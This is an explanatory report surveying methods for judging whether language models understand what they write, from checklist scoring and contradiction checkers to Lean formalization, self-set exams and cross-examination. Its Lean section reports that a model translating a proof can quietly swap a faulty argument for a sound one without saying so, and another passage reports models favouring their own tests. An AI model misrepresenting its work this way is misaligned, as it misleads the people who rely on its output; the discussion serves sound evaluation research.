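For each item, a model extracts whatever the text contains on that point. It does the same for a reference text written by a person, and a judge model compares the two. Recall, $R$, is the share of items on which the marked text includes what the reference has. Precision, $P$, is the share on which the reference includes what the marked text has. The final score combines them:

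$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

A text that leaves things out loses recall, and one that adds false statements loses precision.

The best of 11 models scored 26.8% on average. The models addressed more than 67% of the required points, so much of what they wrote was wrong. The passage about the shop has the same fault. It includes a worked example, as a checklist would require, but the example is wrong, and a marker who only ticked off topics would still give it full marks. The score is out of date, because the models were from 2024 and early 2025, the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some of the tasks also involved condensing long case files, which is different from explaining a concept.

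Two judge models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed closely on the comparisons. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.81 to 0.89 on four tasks, where 1 is perfect. Both could still be wrong in the same way. A more practical worry is that the method rewards similarity to one reference text. A model that illustrated dominance with a different game from the expert's would lose marks unless the checklist accepted any correct example.

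A checklist can show that a text covers a topic without showing that anyone could learn the topic from it. To address this, Lee and colleagues told their judge model to label each concept "well explained", "shallow" or "not mentioned". A concept is well explained only if a learner who didn't already understand it could grasp it from that response alone. A direct explanation has to say what the concept is and show why or how it works, for instance with a derivation or a worked example. A well-aimed question that leads the learner to the idea can also qualify. A bare definition or a promise to explain later is shallow. Any factual error in the main claim about a concept rules out "well explained", and when in doubt the judge must choose "shallow".

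The passage about the shop reads smoothly but does badly by this standard. It defines strict dominance and gives a worked example, but the example is wrong, so the treatment is shallow. Its claim that no player has more than one strictly dominant strategy is also shallow, because it takes up a single sentence with no argument. The passage doesn't mention weak dominance.

Lee and colleagues compared their simulator with 705 sessions in which real people talked to models. In comparisons where the people showed a clear enough difference, the simulator matched its direction 73–74% of the time. This supports the simulator as a whole, but it supports the three labels only indirectly because they are just one part of it.

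A marker could also borrow their system's way of representing order. A model breaks a reference answer into units, usually between 10 and 30, and links unit A to unit B if a learner has to understand A before B. In a chapter on dominance, "payoff" must come before "strictly dominant", which must come before the claim that no player has two strictly dominant strategies. The marker can then look for places where the chapter relies on a unit it has not yet explained.

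The order of a text can matter even when its sentences stay the same. Tao and colleagues trained one model on complete machine-written books and another on the same sections as separate documents. The model trained on complete books averaged 55.90 on 28 benchmarks, and the other averaged 54.88. The difference is small, and they trained each model only once, but it suggests that a model learns something useful from how a book's sections are arranged.

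### Looking for contradictions

The most detailed measurements of consistency within one text come from fiction. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave models 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. A judge model then picked out passages that might conflict and compared them in pairs. For each contradiction, it had to quote both passages and give their positions, so a person can check the finding without rereading the story.

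Longer stories have more room for mistakes, so the study counts errors per 10,000 words. If a story has $e$ errors and $w$ words, its score is $10{,}000 \times e/w$, and a model's score is the average over its stories. These are some of the results:

| Model | Errors per 10,000 words | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 0.113 | 9,050 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.305 | 5,584 |
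| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.520 | 8,929 |
| GPT-4o | 0.711 | 1,241 |
| MiniMax-M1-80k | 3.447 | 1,442 |

All of these models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones have replaced them. Even so, the checker found only about one error for every 11 stories by GPT-5. The measure is informative only for long texts. The passage about the shop has one contradiction in 103 words, or about 97 per 10,000, but one contradiction in so short a text is little evidence of how often the model makes them.

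The number of errors grew roughly in proportion to length. It would have grown with the square of the length if every pair of claims had been equally likely to conflict. The risk in a long chapter is therefore lower than the count of 19,900 pairs suggests, probably because a new sentence usually touches on only a few earlier ones. Contradictions tended to appear 40–60% of the way through a story and to conflict with facts stated 15–30% of the way through.

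To test the checker, Li and colleagues generated 200 stories containing 1,000 planted errors. It found 550 of them, while two professional writers of web novels found 171. The writers read all 200 stories in two days for a dollar a story, so more careful readers would probably have done better. Still, the result suggests that one human reading should not be treated as the standard for this part of the marking. Since the checker missed 45% of the planted errors, the true rates may well be higher than those in the table. But 12% of its reports in this trial were false alarms, even though the stories had an average of five planted errors each. False alarms could be a much larger share of its reports on GPT-5's stories, where it reported so few errors.

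The procedure of extracting, pairing and quoting should transfer to textbooks, as should several of the error types, such as mismatched numbers and changed names. Li and colleagues note that they covered only fiction. A story's facts are invented, so a model can keep them consistent only by tracking what it has written. The facts about dominance are the same on every page, so a model that understands them can stay consistent without remembering its earlier chapters, except for arbitrary choices like notation and the payoffs in an example. A contradiction about the concept itself therefore counts more against a textbook's author than a change of eye colour does against a novelist. The study also treats whatever comes first in a story as true, whereas in a textbook the later statement may be correct.

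*Automated Textbook Auditing with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Cristescu, Dumitran et al., 2026) tested automated marking on real textbooks. In its system, some models look for errors and a judge model removes false alarms. The system reported 56 technical errors in a 283-page Romanian school textbook on computer science. An expert confirmed 35 of these (62.5%), called 13 debatable and rejected 8.

All 18 of the system's reports of invalid program code were correct, but only 8 of its 18 reports of contradictions (44%) were, with 5 debatable and 5 wrong. In the trial with planted story errors, 88% of reports were correct. The comparison is rough because the systems and texts differ, but real contradictions are probably rarer and harder to judge than planted ones. The system also read the book a chapter or less at a time, which made conflicts between distant chapters hard to find. Cristescu and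 colleagues did not measure how many errors it missed.

One confirmed error shows why a marker has to check definitions against a source as well as against the examples. The textbook defined perfect numbers in terms of their prime divisors, but the correct definition uses all the divisors smaller than the number itself, as in 6 = 1 + 2 + 3. The book's example happened to fit the wrong definition too, so comparing the two would not have exposed the error. But for technical subjects, the system looked nothing up and relied on what its models had learned in training. If an evaluator had the same model write and audit a chapter, the model could easily miss its own misconceptions.

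### Lambert's textbook

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, used models while finishing a textbook on training language models with human feedback. In *I wrote an AI textbook* (Interconnects, 2026), Lambert reports that models can get a sentence right but produce chapters with confusing wording, muddled organisation and "random conceptual errors". Well under 1% of the book's sentences came from a model. Models were more useful for checking. GPT-5.5 Pro, for example, found subtle typos throughout a manuscript of 200 to 300 pages. Lambert estimates that models can save an author only 10–20% of the effort.

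Lambert concludes that models are "not able to express the full extent of their knowledge" when a task is open-ended, which allows that they have the knowledge. Lambert also makes the stronger argument that organising what a field already knows compresses it, and that this compression is necessary for insight. If so, models that struggle to present established science clearly should also struggle with its large open problems. On this view, a muddled chapter shows that the model lacks an overall picture of the subject, even if it knows all the parts.

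One reply is that weak writing may reflect training and effort. Developers can train models on mathematics and code by rewarding answers that pass a program's check, but no program can check whether a chapter is clear. Lambert accepts much of this and says good training data for writing is scarce. In a footnote, Lambert describes asking Claude Fable 5 for a great poem about a goldfish. The model answered quickly and, when asked how it had worked, said it had not kept drafts. This self-explanation is weak evidence about what happened inside the model. Lambert thinks models would write better if people made them work at length and consult judge models before answering, but doubts that this would transform their ability.

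If the reply is right, models are like the experts who explain badly, and a muddled chapter is weak evidence against understanding. Suppose that 40% of models that understand a subject can write a clear chapter on it in one pass, and 10% of models that don't understand it can too. A muddled chapter would then lower a 50% estimate that a model understands the subject only to 40%. If planning and revision raised the 40% to 90% and didn't change the 10%, a muddled chapter would lower the estimate to 10%. Lambert's observations would therefore be much stronger evidence if they came from chapters that the models had planned and revised.

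The experiments partly support the reply. Planning alone added almost 3 points to the books in *Beyond Rephrasing*, so at least some of the weakness of one-pass books comes from the procedure. GPT-5's low error rate in fiction suggests that remembering earlier text is no longer much of an obstacle for good models, at least across 9,000 words. But a story without contradictions can still be badly organised, and it is easier to get a high score from a judge model than to satisfy an expert like Lambert.

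Results for newer models are less favourable. Lee and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With simulated novices, 65% of the concepts the models explained were wasted, because the learner lacked the prerequisites or already had too much to take in. With advanced learners, 89% of the explanations were redundant. The models were explaining in conversation to learners that followed fixed rules, so the percentages may not apply to chapters written for people. They do suggest that Lambert is right about organisation, because models in 2026 still often explained things at the wrong time or to the wrong reader. They give much weaker support to the view that the models lacked an overall picture of the subject. To test that view better, experts could mark chapters that current models had planned and revised, mixed in with chapters by people, without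 knowing which were which.

### When a program checks every step

Mathematics can be marked much more strictly if it is written in Lean, a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs so precisely that a computer can check the logic. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains that proofs for human readers skip many obvious steps, but a Lean proof must include every one.

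Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes the most extreme example so far, a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The classification is a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, in more than 500 articles and roughly 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents, directed by staff at the company Axiom Math, produced the Lean version over 24 days, and the company released it in October 2026. It has 43.1 million lines, and Lean has checked every step.

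The work exposed errors in the published articles. Most were minor, such as typos, mistakes in tables and missing assumptions, but 34 were more noteworthy. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report a problem in a published argument for one important step, the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which they avoided by using a different argument. Experts reading a long text in the ordinary way can evidently miss errors for decades.

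This achievement also bears on Lambert's argument, because it shows that models can keep an enormous piece of work logically consistent when a program can reject any faulty step. But the project's staff gave the agents a plan to start from, and Lambert finds models bad at producing plans. The agents also didn't have to make the result pleasant to read.

Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, released in November 2026, is the nearest thing to proof-checking a textbook. The Stacks Project is a reference work of about 7,500 pages on algebraic geometry, and the Lean version has about 16 million lines. Axiom separates code that a person has compared with the original text from code by AI agents that nobody has yet compared with it. Lean has checked the proofs in both parts, but the separation is still necessary because Lean cannot confirm that a valid proof proves what the textbook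 says.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) explain why this gap is serious in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*. A model translating a written proof into Lean succeeds if Lean accepts the result, even if the model has replaced a faulty argument with a sound one without saying so. They show that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, does not correspond to the written proof, so even if the Lean proof is valid, it does not show that the written one is. Translating a whole book faithfully is harder still, because every definition and statement has to keep its meaning.

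Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, found a milder version of the problem in Anthropic's proof. The final theorem is the right one, but some intermediate results are narrower than those in the papers they come from, or use different definitions. None of the differences Asher investigated was a mathematical error. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) adds that AI-generated Lean code needs some tests before anyone relies on it. In many cases nobody has yet run these tests systematically, including for the 722 mathematics papers OpenAI released in October, about 45% of which came with Lean code.

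The passage about the shop shows what such a check can and cannot catch. With the correct definition, Lean would reject any proof that a low price is strictly dominant, because the proof would need 2 > 2. But suppose the model had wrongly defined a strictly dominant strategy as one whose payoff is *at least* as high as any other's. Lean would accept the definition, since definitions can't be proved or disproved, and would then accept the verdict about the shop. Only the proof of claim 2 would fail, because two strategies with identical payoffs could both meet the weaker definition, so a player could have more than one. Without claim 2, the wrong definition could go undetected until someone compared it with a textbook.

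## Questioning the model about what it wrote

The mistake about the tie in the shop passage could be a slip or a misunderstanding. To find out which, an examiner can open a new conversation and ask the model whether a strategy is strictly dominant if it ties with another in one case and beats it in every other. An answer of "no" suggests a slip, while "yes" suggests a misunderstanding that will probably affect the rest of the chapter.

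The questions can come from the model itself, from a set fixed in advance, or from an outside examiner who reads each answer before asking the next question. The evaluator also has to decide whether the model can see its chapter while it answers. Careful reading may be enough to answer the questions if the chapter is visible, whereas hiding it makes the model rely on what it learned in training, which is usually what the evaluator wants to measure.

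### A model that sets its own exam

Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro (2025), in *Explain-Query-Test*, had a single model do everything. For each concept, the procedure is:

1. The model writes a detailed explanation, including background, key principles, applications and examples.
2. From that explanation, the model writes multiple-choice questions with an answer key. Each question has to make sense on its own, and it may have several correct options.
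3. The model rewords each question three times.
4. The model answers every version without seeing the explanation, selecting all the options it considers correct.

The concepts came from MMLU-Pro, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark with 14 subject categories. With 20 concepts per category and 20 questions per concept (including rewordings), each model received 5,600 questions. The five models were GPT-4o, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 405B, all from 2024 and since replaced.

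The models were less accurate on these questions than on MMLU-Pro itself. The drop was large in biology and psychology, where they had done well on the benchmark, and smaller in law and engineering, where they had done worse. The paper shows the size of each drop only in a bar chart. Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro report a significant gap between how well models explain concepts and how well they answer questions about their explanations.

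The drop is weak evidence for that conclusion. Nobody marked the explanations, so the comparison is between two sets of exam questions with different formats. An MMLU-Pro question has one correct option, while the paper's sample question, on graph theory, has ten options, five of them correct. If an answer counts only when every letter is right, a model that judges each option correctly 95% of the time will get only about 60% of such questions right ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$). The pattern across subjects isn't surprising, because the two sets of scores were only moderately correlated. Subjects with unusually high scores on one set would therefore tend to have less unusual scores on the other.

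### Scoring answers to reworded questions

The paper also measures whether rewording a question changes the answer. Its answer consistency score is

$$1 - \frac{\text{distinct answers} - 1}{\text{answers}}.$$

A question and its three rewordings produce four answers. If these are B, B, B and C, there are two distinct answers, and the score is $1 - 1/4 = 0.75$. If all four are different, the score is $1 - 3/4 = 0.25$, although the paper says it is 0. Dividing by one less than the number of answers, here 3 instead of 4, would fix this and give B, B, B, C a score of 0.67.

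Each extra distinct answer lowers the score by 0.25, so the average scores also give a range for how often each model changed its answer at least once.

| Model | Average consistency score | Questions on which the answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.97 | 4–12% |
| GPT-4o | 0.95 | 7–20% |
| Llama 405B | 0.92 | 11–32% |
| o1-preview | 0.91 | 12–36% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.85 | 20–60% |

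A score of 0.85 sounds high, but it could mean that the model wavered on more than half of the questions.

The score also doesn't depend on how the answers are distributed, so B, B, C, C gets 0.75 as well. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which gave models a graduate economics exam, instead counts how many times a model changes its answer. Models answered each problem five times, and a model that changed its answer $a$ times scored $(5-a)/5$. A model that alternated between B and C would get 0.2 on this index and 0.8 on the previous one.

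Neither index measures whether the answers are right. In the economics exam, models that were not asked for an explanation got 55% of the ordinary problems right, with an average consistency of 0.86. When the problems contained a red herring, accuracy fell to 44%, but consistency was 0.87 because the models repeated many of their wrong answers.

### What a high score proves

Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro make a stronger claim about accuracy on self-written questions, which they call loop accuracy. They write $K$ for the model's internal knowledge, $g$ for the step from knowledge to explanation, $h$ for the step from explanation to questions, and $f$ for the step from questions to answers. High loop accuracy, they argue, implies that

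$$f(h(g(K))) \approx K,$$

and so shows that the model reasons effectively and consistently, even if its explanations and questions have flaws. Their reason is that everything comes from the same $K$.

But a mistake can also go unnoticed because the explanation, the answer key and the test answers all come from the same model. Suppose a model wrongly believes that strict dominance allows ties. It states this in its explanation, marks "a low price is strictly dominant for the shop" as correct in its answer key, and picks that option in the test. Its loop accuracy could be 100% even though it is wrong about every tie.

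Wrong answers in the key can inflate the score. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 questions, 100 have a wrong answer in the key. The model gets 855 of the other 900 right. On the 100 with a wrong key, it repeats its mistake 80 times and gives the correct answer 20 times, but those 20 answers are marked wrong. Its loop accuracy is 93.5%, although only 87.5% of its answers are true.

*Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured this kind of bias in seven models that wrote tests in mathematics and language understanding. Each model's score was its accuracy divided by the group's average, so an average model scored 1. Models scored higher on their own tests than on human-written ones, by 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. Repeating the mistakes in their own answer keys accounted for 67% of the bias in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. The rest came from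 choosing topics that suited them and from familiar wording. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) found a bias in translation tests large enough that every model ranked itself first when it both wrote the test and graded the results.

One remedy in *Silencer* is to show the model writing the questions other models' answers before it finalizes the answer key. This should help, but different models can make the same mistakes. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) found that GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were each over 90% accurate on past stock-market prices, but their errors coincided more than twice as often as expected by chance.

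Self-written questions can also be too easy. The sample question on graph theory asks for the field's key characteristics. Its wrong options include claims that the field deals exclusively with weighted graphs and that it dates from the late 20th century. GPT-4o selected exactly the five correct options, but someone could do that after reading an encyclopedia entry and still be unable to find a cycle in a drawing of a graph.

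When a model writes the questions, much of the explanation may also go untested. *Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026) found that models writing questions about a document concentrate on a few prominent passages, and that headings and formatting influence which ones they choose. The problem was smaller when something other than the model picked the passages. For a chapter on dominance, the evaluator could require one question per paragraph so the model can't skip the paragraph on ties.

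A low score is also ambiguous. Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro acknowledge that the cause could be a poor explanation, a badly written question or weak reasoning. The answer key may also be too narrow, since *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found that tests written by models reject too many correct alternatives. Still, if a question is sound and the model's answer conflicts with its own key, the model must have been wrong at least once. An evaluator can therefore use the procedure to find errors, but a high score does not prove that there are none.

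### Questions with an independent key

A fixed question set keeps a model from grading its own work, because the correct answers come from a source other than the model. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) contains the best-known experiments of this kind. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the results are dated, but the idea behind them is still influential.

The paper opens with a line from Feynman, "What I cannot create, I do not understand", and then asks whether the converse holds for AI. Its hypothesis is that models learn to produce expert-like work by training directly on such work, so their ability to produce it doesn't depend on understanding it. Let $g$ be performance at producing something and $u$ performance at understanding it. For a task $t$, the hypothesis is that

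$$g(\text{human}, t) = g(\text{model}, t) \implies u(\text{human}, t) - u(\text{model}, t) > \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a reasonably large gap. In other words, a person who could write as well as the model would understand the result noticeably better.

In the "selective" test, models and people either wrote an answer or chose the correct one from a list. On 10 of 13 language datasets, at least one of the two models matched or beat people at writing but did worse than them at choosing. Both models did so on 7 of the 13. When GPT-4 had to choose the correct summary of a news article, it was right 100% of the time if the wrong options were off topic but only 19% of the time if they were subtly wrong, while people remained accurate. The experimenters made these harder options for only two of the language datasets, and the news summaries gave the more extreme result.

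In the "interrogative" test, models answered multiple-choice questions about their own text. For example, a model wrote an article to fit a given summary, then had to pick out that summary from several, so the correct answer was set before the article was written. The models could still see the article when they answered, so their frequent errors were failures to read what they had written. In *Explain-Query-Test*, by contrast, a model has to answer without its text.

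People did better than the models on questions about the models' texts. But the hypothesis is about people answering questions on their own writing, which the experiment did not test. The researchers assumed that people would do this almost perfectly. This is plausible for a paragraph, but less so for a textbook, whose author could easily forget parts of it. The paper's evidence from images comes from comparing an image generator, Midjourney, with separate systems for interpreting images, so it does not show a gap within any one system.

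Later work doesn't support the paradox as a general rule. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, had models write several answers to each question and then choose the best. In 54 of 56 combinations of model and task, the chosen answers were not significantly better than answers picked at random. This suggests models of that period were poor at judging their own work, but doesn't show they were worse at judging than at writing. *The Generative AI Paradox on Evaluation* (2024) gives an example of GPT-4 answering a question correctly and then misjudging that answer.

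Newer models are often better at checking facts than at producing them. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, and it was right 50% of the time. When they proposed a score, it accepted 80% of the true ones and rejected 88% of the false ones. Guessing would get half of these yes-or-no questions right, but on a scale where guessing is 0 and perfection is 1, the model still scored 0.68, compared with 0.50 for producing the scores. In experiments, smaller models trained on invented facts learned to recognise a fact before they could produce it. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* describes this as the usual finding in the wider literature, but notes some contrary results.

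Some image models show the same pattern. *GENIUS* (2026) found that models often answered questions about what a picture should contain but failed to draw it. *GIR-Bench* (2025) attributes similar failures partly to a narrow connection between the language model and a separate image generator. *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) found that the gap between these two abilities first grows as models improve, then shrinks.

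A model can be better at writing than at answering questions, or the reverse, depending on the task. For a chapter on dominance, a fixed set of questions might consist of 20 payoff tables, several with ties, whose solutions the evaluator has already checked. The same set would work for any model's chapter, which makes comparisons fair, but it couldn't include questions about an example from one particular chapter, such as the shop.

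### An examiner who follows up

In *LM vs LM*, Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023) had an examiner question a model about a factual claim it had made. The examiner was either another model or the same model with different instructions. It read the answers, asked follow-up questions based on them for up to five turns, and then decided whether the claim was correct. A typical examination had six or seven questions. With GPT-3 and the original ChatGPT, the method generally caught more than 70% of false claims, and about 80% or more of the claims it rejected were false.

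Cohen and colleagues credit the follow-up questions with much of this. On one dataset, removing them reduced GPT-3's $F_1$ score for detecting false claims from 78.0 to 68.3. However, the 78.0 came from the majority verdict of three examinations. A single examination with follow-ups scored 68.5, only 0.2 points higher than the score without them, so repeating the examination may have mattered more than asking follow-up questions.

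The method also misses false beliefs that are consistent with each other. In one examination, the model had claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices. When the examiner asked how many vertices an octahedron has, the model repeated "eight" and added that three edges meet at each. An octahedron has six vertices, with four edges at each. Both of the model's answers are true of a cube, so they didn't contradict each other.

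A better question would have brought in something else the model probably knew, such as that an octahedron has eight faces. In any convex solid with flat faces, the number of vertices minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. Eight vertices with three edges each make 12 edges, since every edge joins two vertices. But $8 - 12 + 8 = 4$, so the vertex, edge and face counts can't all be right.

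The same approach works for dominance. An examiner who suspects that a model thinks a strictly dominant strategy can tie with another can show it a game in which two strategies have identical payoffs and both beat all the others. The model would then have to give up either that view or its claim that no player has more than one strictly dominant strategy.

Good follow-up questions are difficult to generate automatically. *Cross-Examiner* (Villa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that breaks a model's explanation into simple statements and turns them into yes-or-no questions, each paired with the answer that would be consistent with the explanation. The best version produced a fully sound question with the correct expected answer in 45% of attempts, compared with 38% for a model working without the system. Another 30% of the best version's attempts produced nothing usable. The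 experiment covered explanations of 20 answers, and in these the model was explaining its own answers rather than teaching a lesson. The questions tended to be better when the explanation had more sentences, which is encouraging for long texts.

*Benchmarking Foundation Models with Language-Model-as-an-Examiner* (2023) tells its examiner to ask only follow-up questions that it could confidently answer itself. This is sensible, but a model can be confident and wrong, so a person or a program should check the expected answer when the subject allows it. A few lines of code are enough to check an answer about dominance.

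### Which rules for students also work for models

Cho's simulations with the introductory physics agent produced unusually specific rules for an examiner. Some work equally well when the candidate is a model, but others need changing.

A student must choose an answer before giving reasons, because a list of possibilities gives the examiner no claim to test. A model should also have to give one definite verdict, but forcing it to answer immediately could make it look less capable than it is, since it may do better if it can reason first. In *Wrong and More Confident*, asking for an explanation raised accuracy on ordinary problems from 55% to 62%. The examiner should therefore let the model reason, then hold it to its final answer.

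Cho asks students to restate textbook-sounding answers without technical terms, at most twice per conversation. This reveals much less about a model, which can reword almost anything and has probably read many plain-language accounts of the concept. The rule wasn't sufficient even in the simulations, where a scripted student who pasted in answers and then reworded them scored 4 out of 6 on an early version. After Cho added questions about cases that the student's wrong or incomplete answers could not explain, that student scored 0 or 1 in four of six runs. With models, the examiner should rely mainly on new cases.

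The examiner should change only one detail at a time, because if two change, the examiner can't tell which one caused a different answer. This rule applies fully to models. In the shop example, the examiner can vary what a high price earns against a low-price rival and keep what a low price earns at 2.

| High price earns | Is a low price strictly dominant? | Answer from a model that accepts ties |
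|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes |
| 3 | No | No |

Only the middle case exposes the misunderstanding, but the other two show that the model isn't simply saying "yes" or "no" every time.

A student who can tell from the examiner's reply that an answer was right has no reason to reconsider it. Cho therefore responds the same way to right and wrong answers, with a follow-up that quotes the student exactly and then changes the case. The agent praised students more when it was told not to use certain phrases of praise. When it was told instead that replies to right and wrong answers must be indistinguishable, it gave no praise in 16 replies.

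Models need protection from leading questions at least as much as people do. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) found that, in conversations about medical questions, some models that had at first declined to answer later adopted correct and incorrect suggestions at nearly the same rate. If an examiner asks "Isn't it a high price?" and the model agrees, that shows very little about what it understands.

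Challen and Zilles (2026), in *Scalable Conversational Assessment*, reduce the risk of leaks by dividing the examiner's job between two models. The model that talks to the student receives only what to ask next. A hidden evaluator has the marking criteria and decides whether to follow up or move on. Reviewing transcripts also led them to credit students only for ideas the students had contributed themselves. An evaluator questioning a model should do the same, since a model can easily pick up the right idea from the wording of a question.

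Before each reply, Cho's agent compares the student's latest answer with everything the student has said. If two claims conflict, it quotes both and asks which one the student wants to keep, and why. A questioner testing a model should do the same, and should also compare its answers with the whole chapter it wrote.

Cho allows only two follow-ups per question, plus one about conflicting claims, because students get tired and a long interrogation suggests that something is wrong. Models don't get tired, but a long interrogation could still influence their answers. The examiner can check for this by asking the same question again in a fresh conversation, which is impossible with students. If the model gets the changed case right there but wrong after a series of challenges, the conversation probably caused the error. If it keeps getting the case wrong in fresh conversations, it more likely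 misunderstands the concept.

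## Testing whether the model can use what it explained

Follow-up questions stay close to the chapter the model wrote, so the next step is to test whether the model can apply its definition to new cases. This is like asking a patient to measure out a dose instead of only explaining it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* tests this by asking models to classify examples, generate them under constraints, and edit them.

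### The three tasks on strict dominance

In a classification task, the model sees an example and has to say whether it fits the concept. Suppose the evaluator asks whether Up is strictly dominant in this game, where the numbers are the first player's payoffs:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 4 | 2 |
| Down | 1 | 2 |

Up wins against Left but ties against Right, so the answer is no. A model that accepts ties will say yes, and one that guesses will be right half the time.

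In a generation task, the model has to build an example that meets certain constraints. For strict dominance, the benchmark's constraints specify whether one player or both must have a strictly dominant strategy, and fix some of the payoffs. For instance, the model might have to build a game in which only the first player has a strictly dominant strategy, and that strategy pays 4 against Left and 7 against Right. If the strategy is Up, then Down has to pay less than 4 against Left and less than 7 against Right. The second player must not have a strictly dominant strategy, which is easiest to arrange by making Left better against Up and Right better against Down. This game works (the first player's payoff comes first in each cell):

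| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 4, 3 | 7, 1 |
| Down | 2, 0 | 5, 6 |

In an editing task, the model has to change an example so that it starts or stops fitting the concept. In the game from the start of the report, Up yields 3 and 1 while Down yields 2 and 2. Raising the 1 to 3 makes Up strictly dominant, but raising it to 2 only creates a tie.

A model that accepts ties could pass this last task, because every whole number from 3 to 9 is also a correct answer. It could also pass the generation task by building a game without ties. When the model chooses the case, it can avoid the hard ones by chance. The evaluator can prevent this by asking for the smallest whole number that makes Up strictly dominant. The correct answer is 3, but a model that accepts ties would answer 2.

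A model can also fail a generation task even if it knows exactly what strict dominance is, because it has to satisfy several conditions at once and may lose track of one.

### How the potemkin benchmark works

The benchmark covers 32 concepts in three domains. Its makers obtained and marked the examples differently in each.

| Domain | Concepts | Source of the examples to classify | Who marked generated and edited examples |
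|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 12, such as haiku and slant rhyme | The paper's authors and recent poetry competitions | The paper's authors |
| Game theory | 9, such as strict dominance and Pareto optimality | Economics PhD students | A program |
| Psychological biases | 11, such as the sunk cost fallacy | 40 Reddit posts, labelled by psychologists | Psychologists |

The poems came from competitions held after the models' training data ended, which reduces the risk that the models had seen them in training. Each literary and game theory concept had five true examples and five false ones. For each Reddit post, the model had to say whether the writer showed each of two biases.

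In the generation tasks, models had to write literary examples that fit a theme, followed a rule of form and included a particular word. Their examples of psychological biases had to show two biases and avoid a third. In the editing tasks, models filled gaps in literary examples, changed games, or added a line of dialogue to a Reddit post to make it clearly show a bias or clearly not show it.

The seven models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 (70B), Qwen2-VL (72B), DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. All date from 2024 or early 2025, and their developers have since released better models. Each model defined every concept, and the paper's authors judged 94.2% of the 224 definitions correct. The models also made 2,030 classifications and 791 edits, and generated 224 examples.

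The paper then calculates a potemkin rate, using only the concepts that a model had defined correctly. The overall rates were 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. (The conference version's main table prints 0.44 for classification, but its own figures for the seven models average 0.55, and so does its appendix.)

### What the rates mean

The classification rate of 0.55 means that models got 27.5% of the classifications wrong, not 55%. The rate is twice the share of wrong answers, so that a model that guesses gets a rate of 1.

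The other two rates should not be halved, because models got about 40% of the generation and editing tasks wrong. According to the paper's appendix, the doubling applies to classification, and the figures confirm that it doesn't apply elsewhere. GPT-4o's generation rate in game theory was 0.78, or 7 wrong out of 9, whereas doubling could only have produced an even number of ninths. Similarly, several models had an editing rate of 0.25 on the 12 literary concepts, which is 3 out of 12.

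Doubling the error rate makes sense if a model either knows an answer or guesses. A model that knows 45% of the answers and guesses the other 55% will get 27.5% wrong, so doubling recovers the share it didn't know. But a model that consistently applies a wrong rule isn't guessing. If it accepts ties and a fifth of the games contain one, it will get 20% wrong, and reporting this as 0.40 makes the problem look larger. The plain percentage of wrong answers is easier to interpret if the reader knows what score guessing would get.

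The table gives the percentage of wrong answers in each domain, averaged over the seven models from their individual rates.

| Domain | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

Game theory was the easiest domain for classifying and by far the hardest for generating, while psychological biases were the reverse. If the rates mainly measured how well models understood the concepts, we would expect the domains to rank similarly on each task. The difference suggests that the rates depend heavily on the items and how they are marked. A program checks every number in a game and rejects any mistake, whereas a psychologist may accept any recognisable example of a bias.

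The overall editing rate is also mostly a result about game theory, which supplied 630 of the 791 edits.

### Objections to the benchmark

The most serious weakness is that the paper has no results for people. It offers only examples of mistakes that people supposedly wouldn't make. In one convincing example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with "soft" where it needed a rhyme for "out". But hand-picked mistakes don't show how often people would fail.

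People who can explain a concept would probably often fail to use it, at least for some concepts. Far more people can say that a Shakespearean sonnet has 14 lines of iambic pentameter and a particular rhyme scheme than could write one on a set theme that also contained a set word. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) points out that even people who can explain how to tell odd numbers from even ones often mistake 798 for odd. To claim that models fail in a way people don't, researchers would have to find people who define the concepts correctly, give them the same items, and compare the error rates. Economics students could answer the game theory items in an afternoon.

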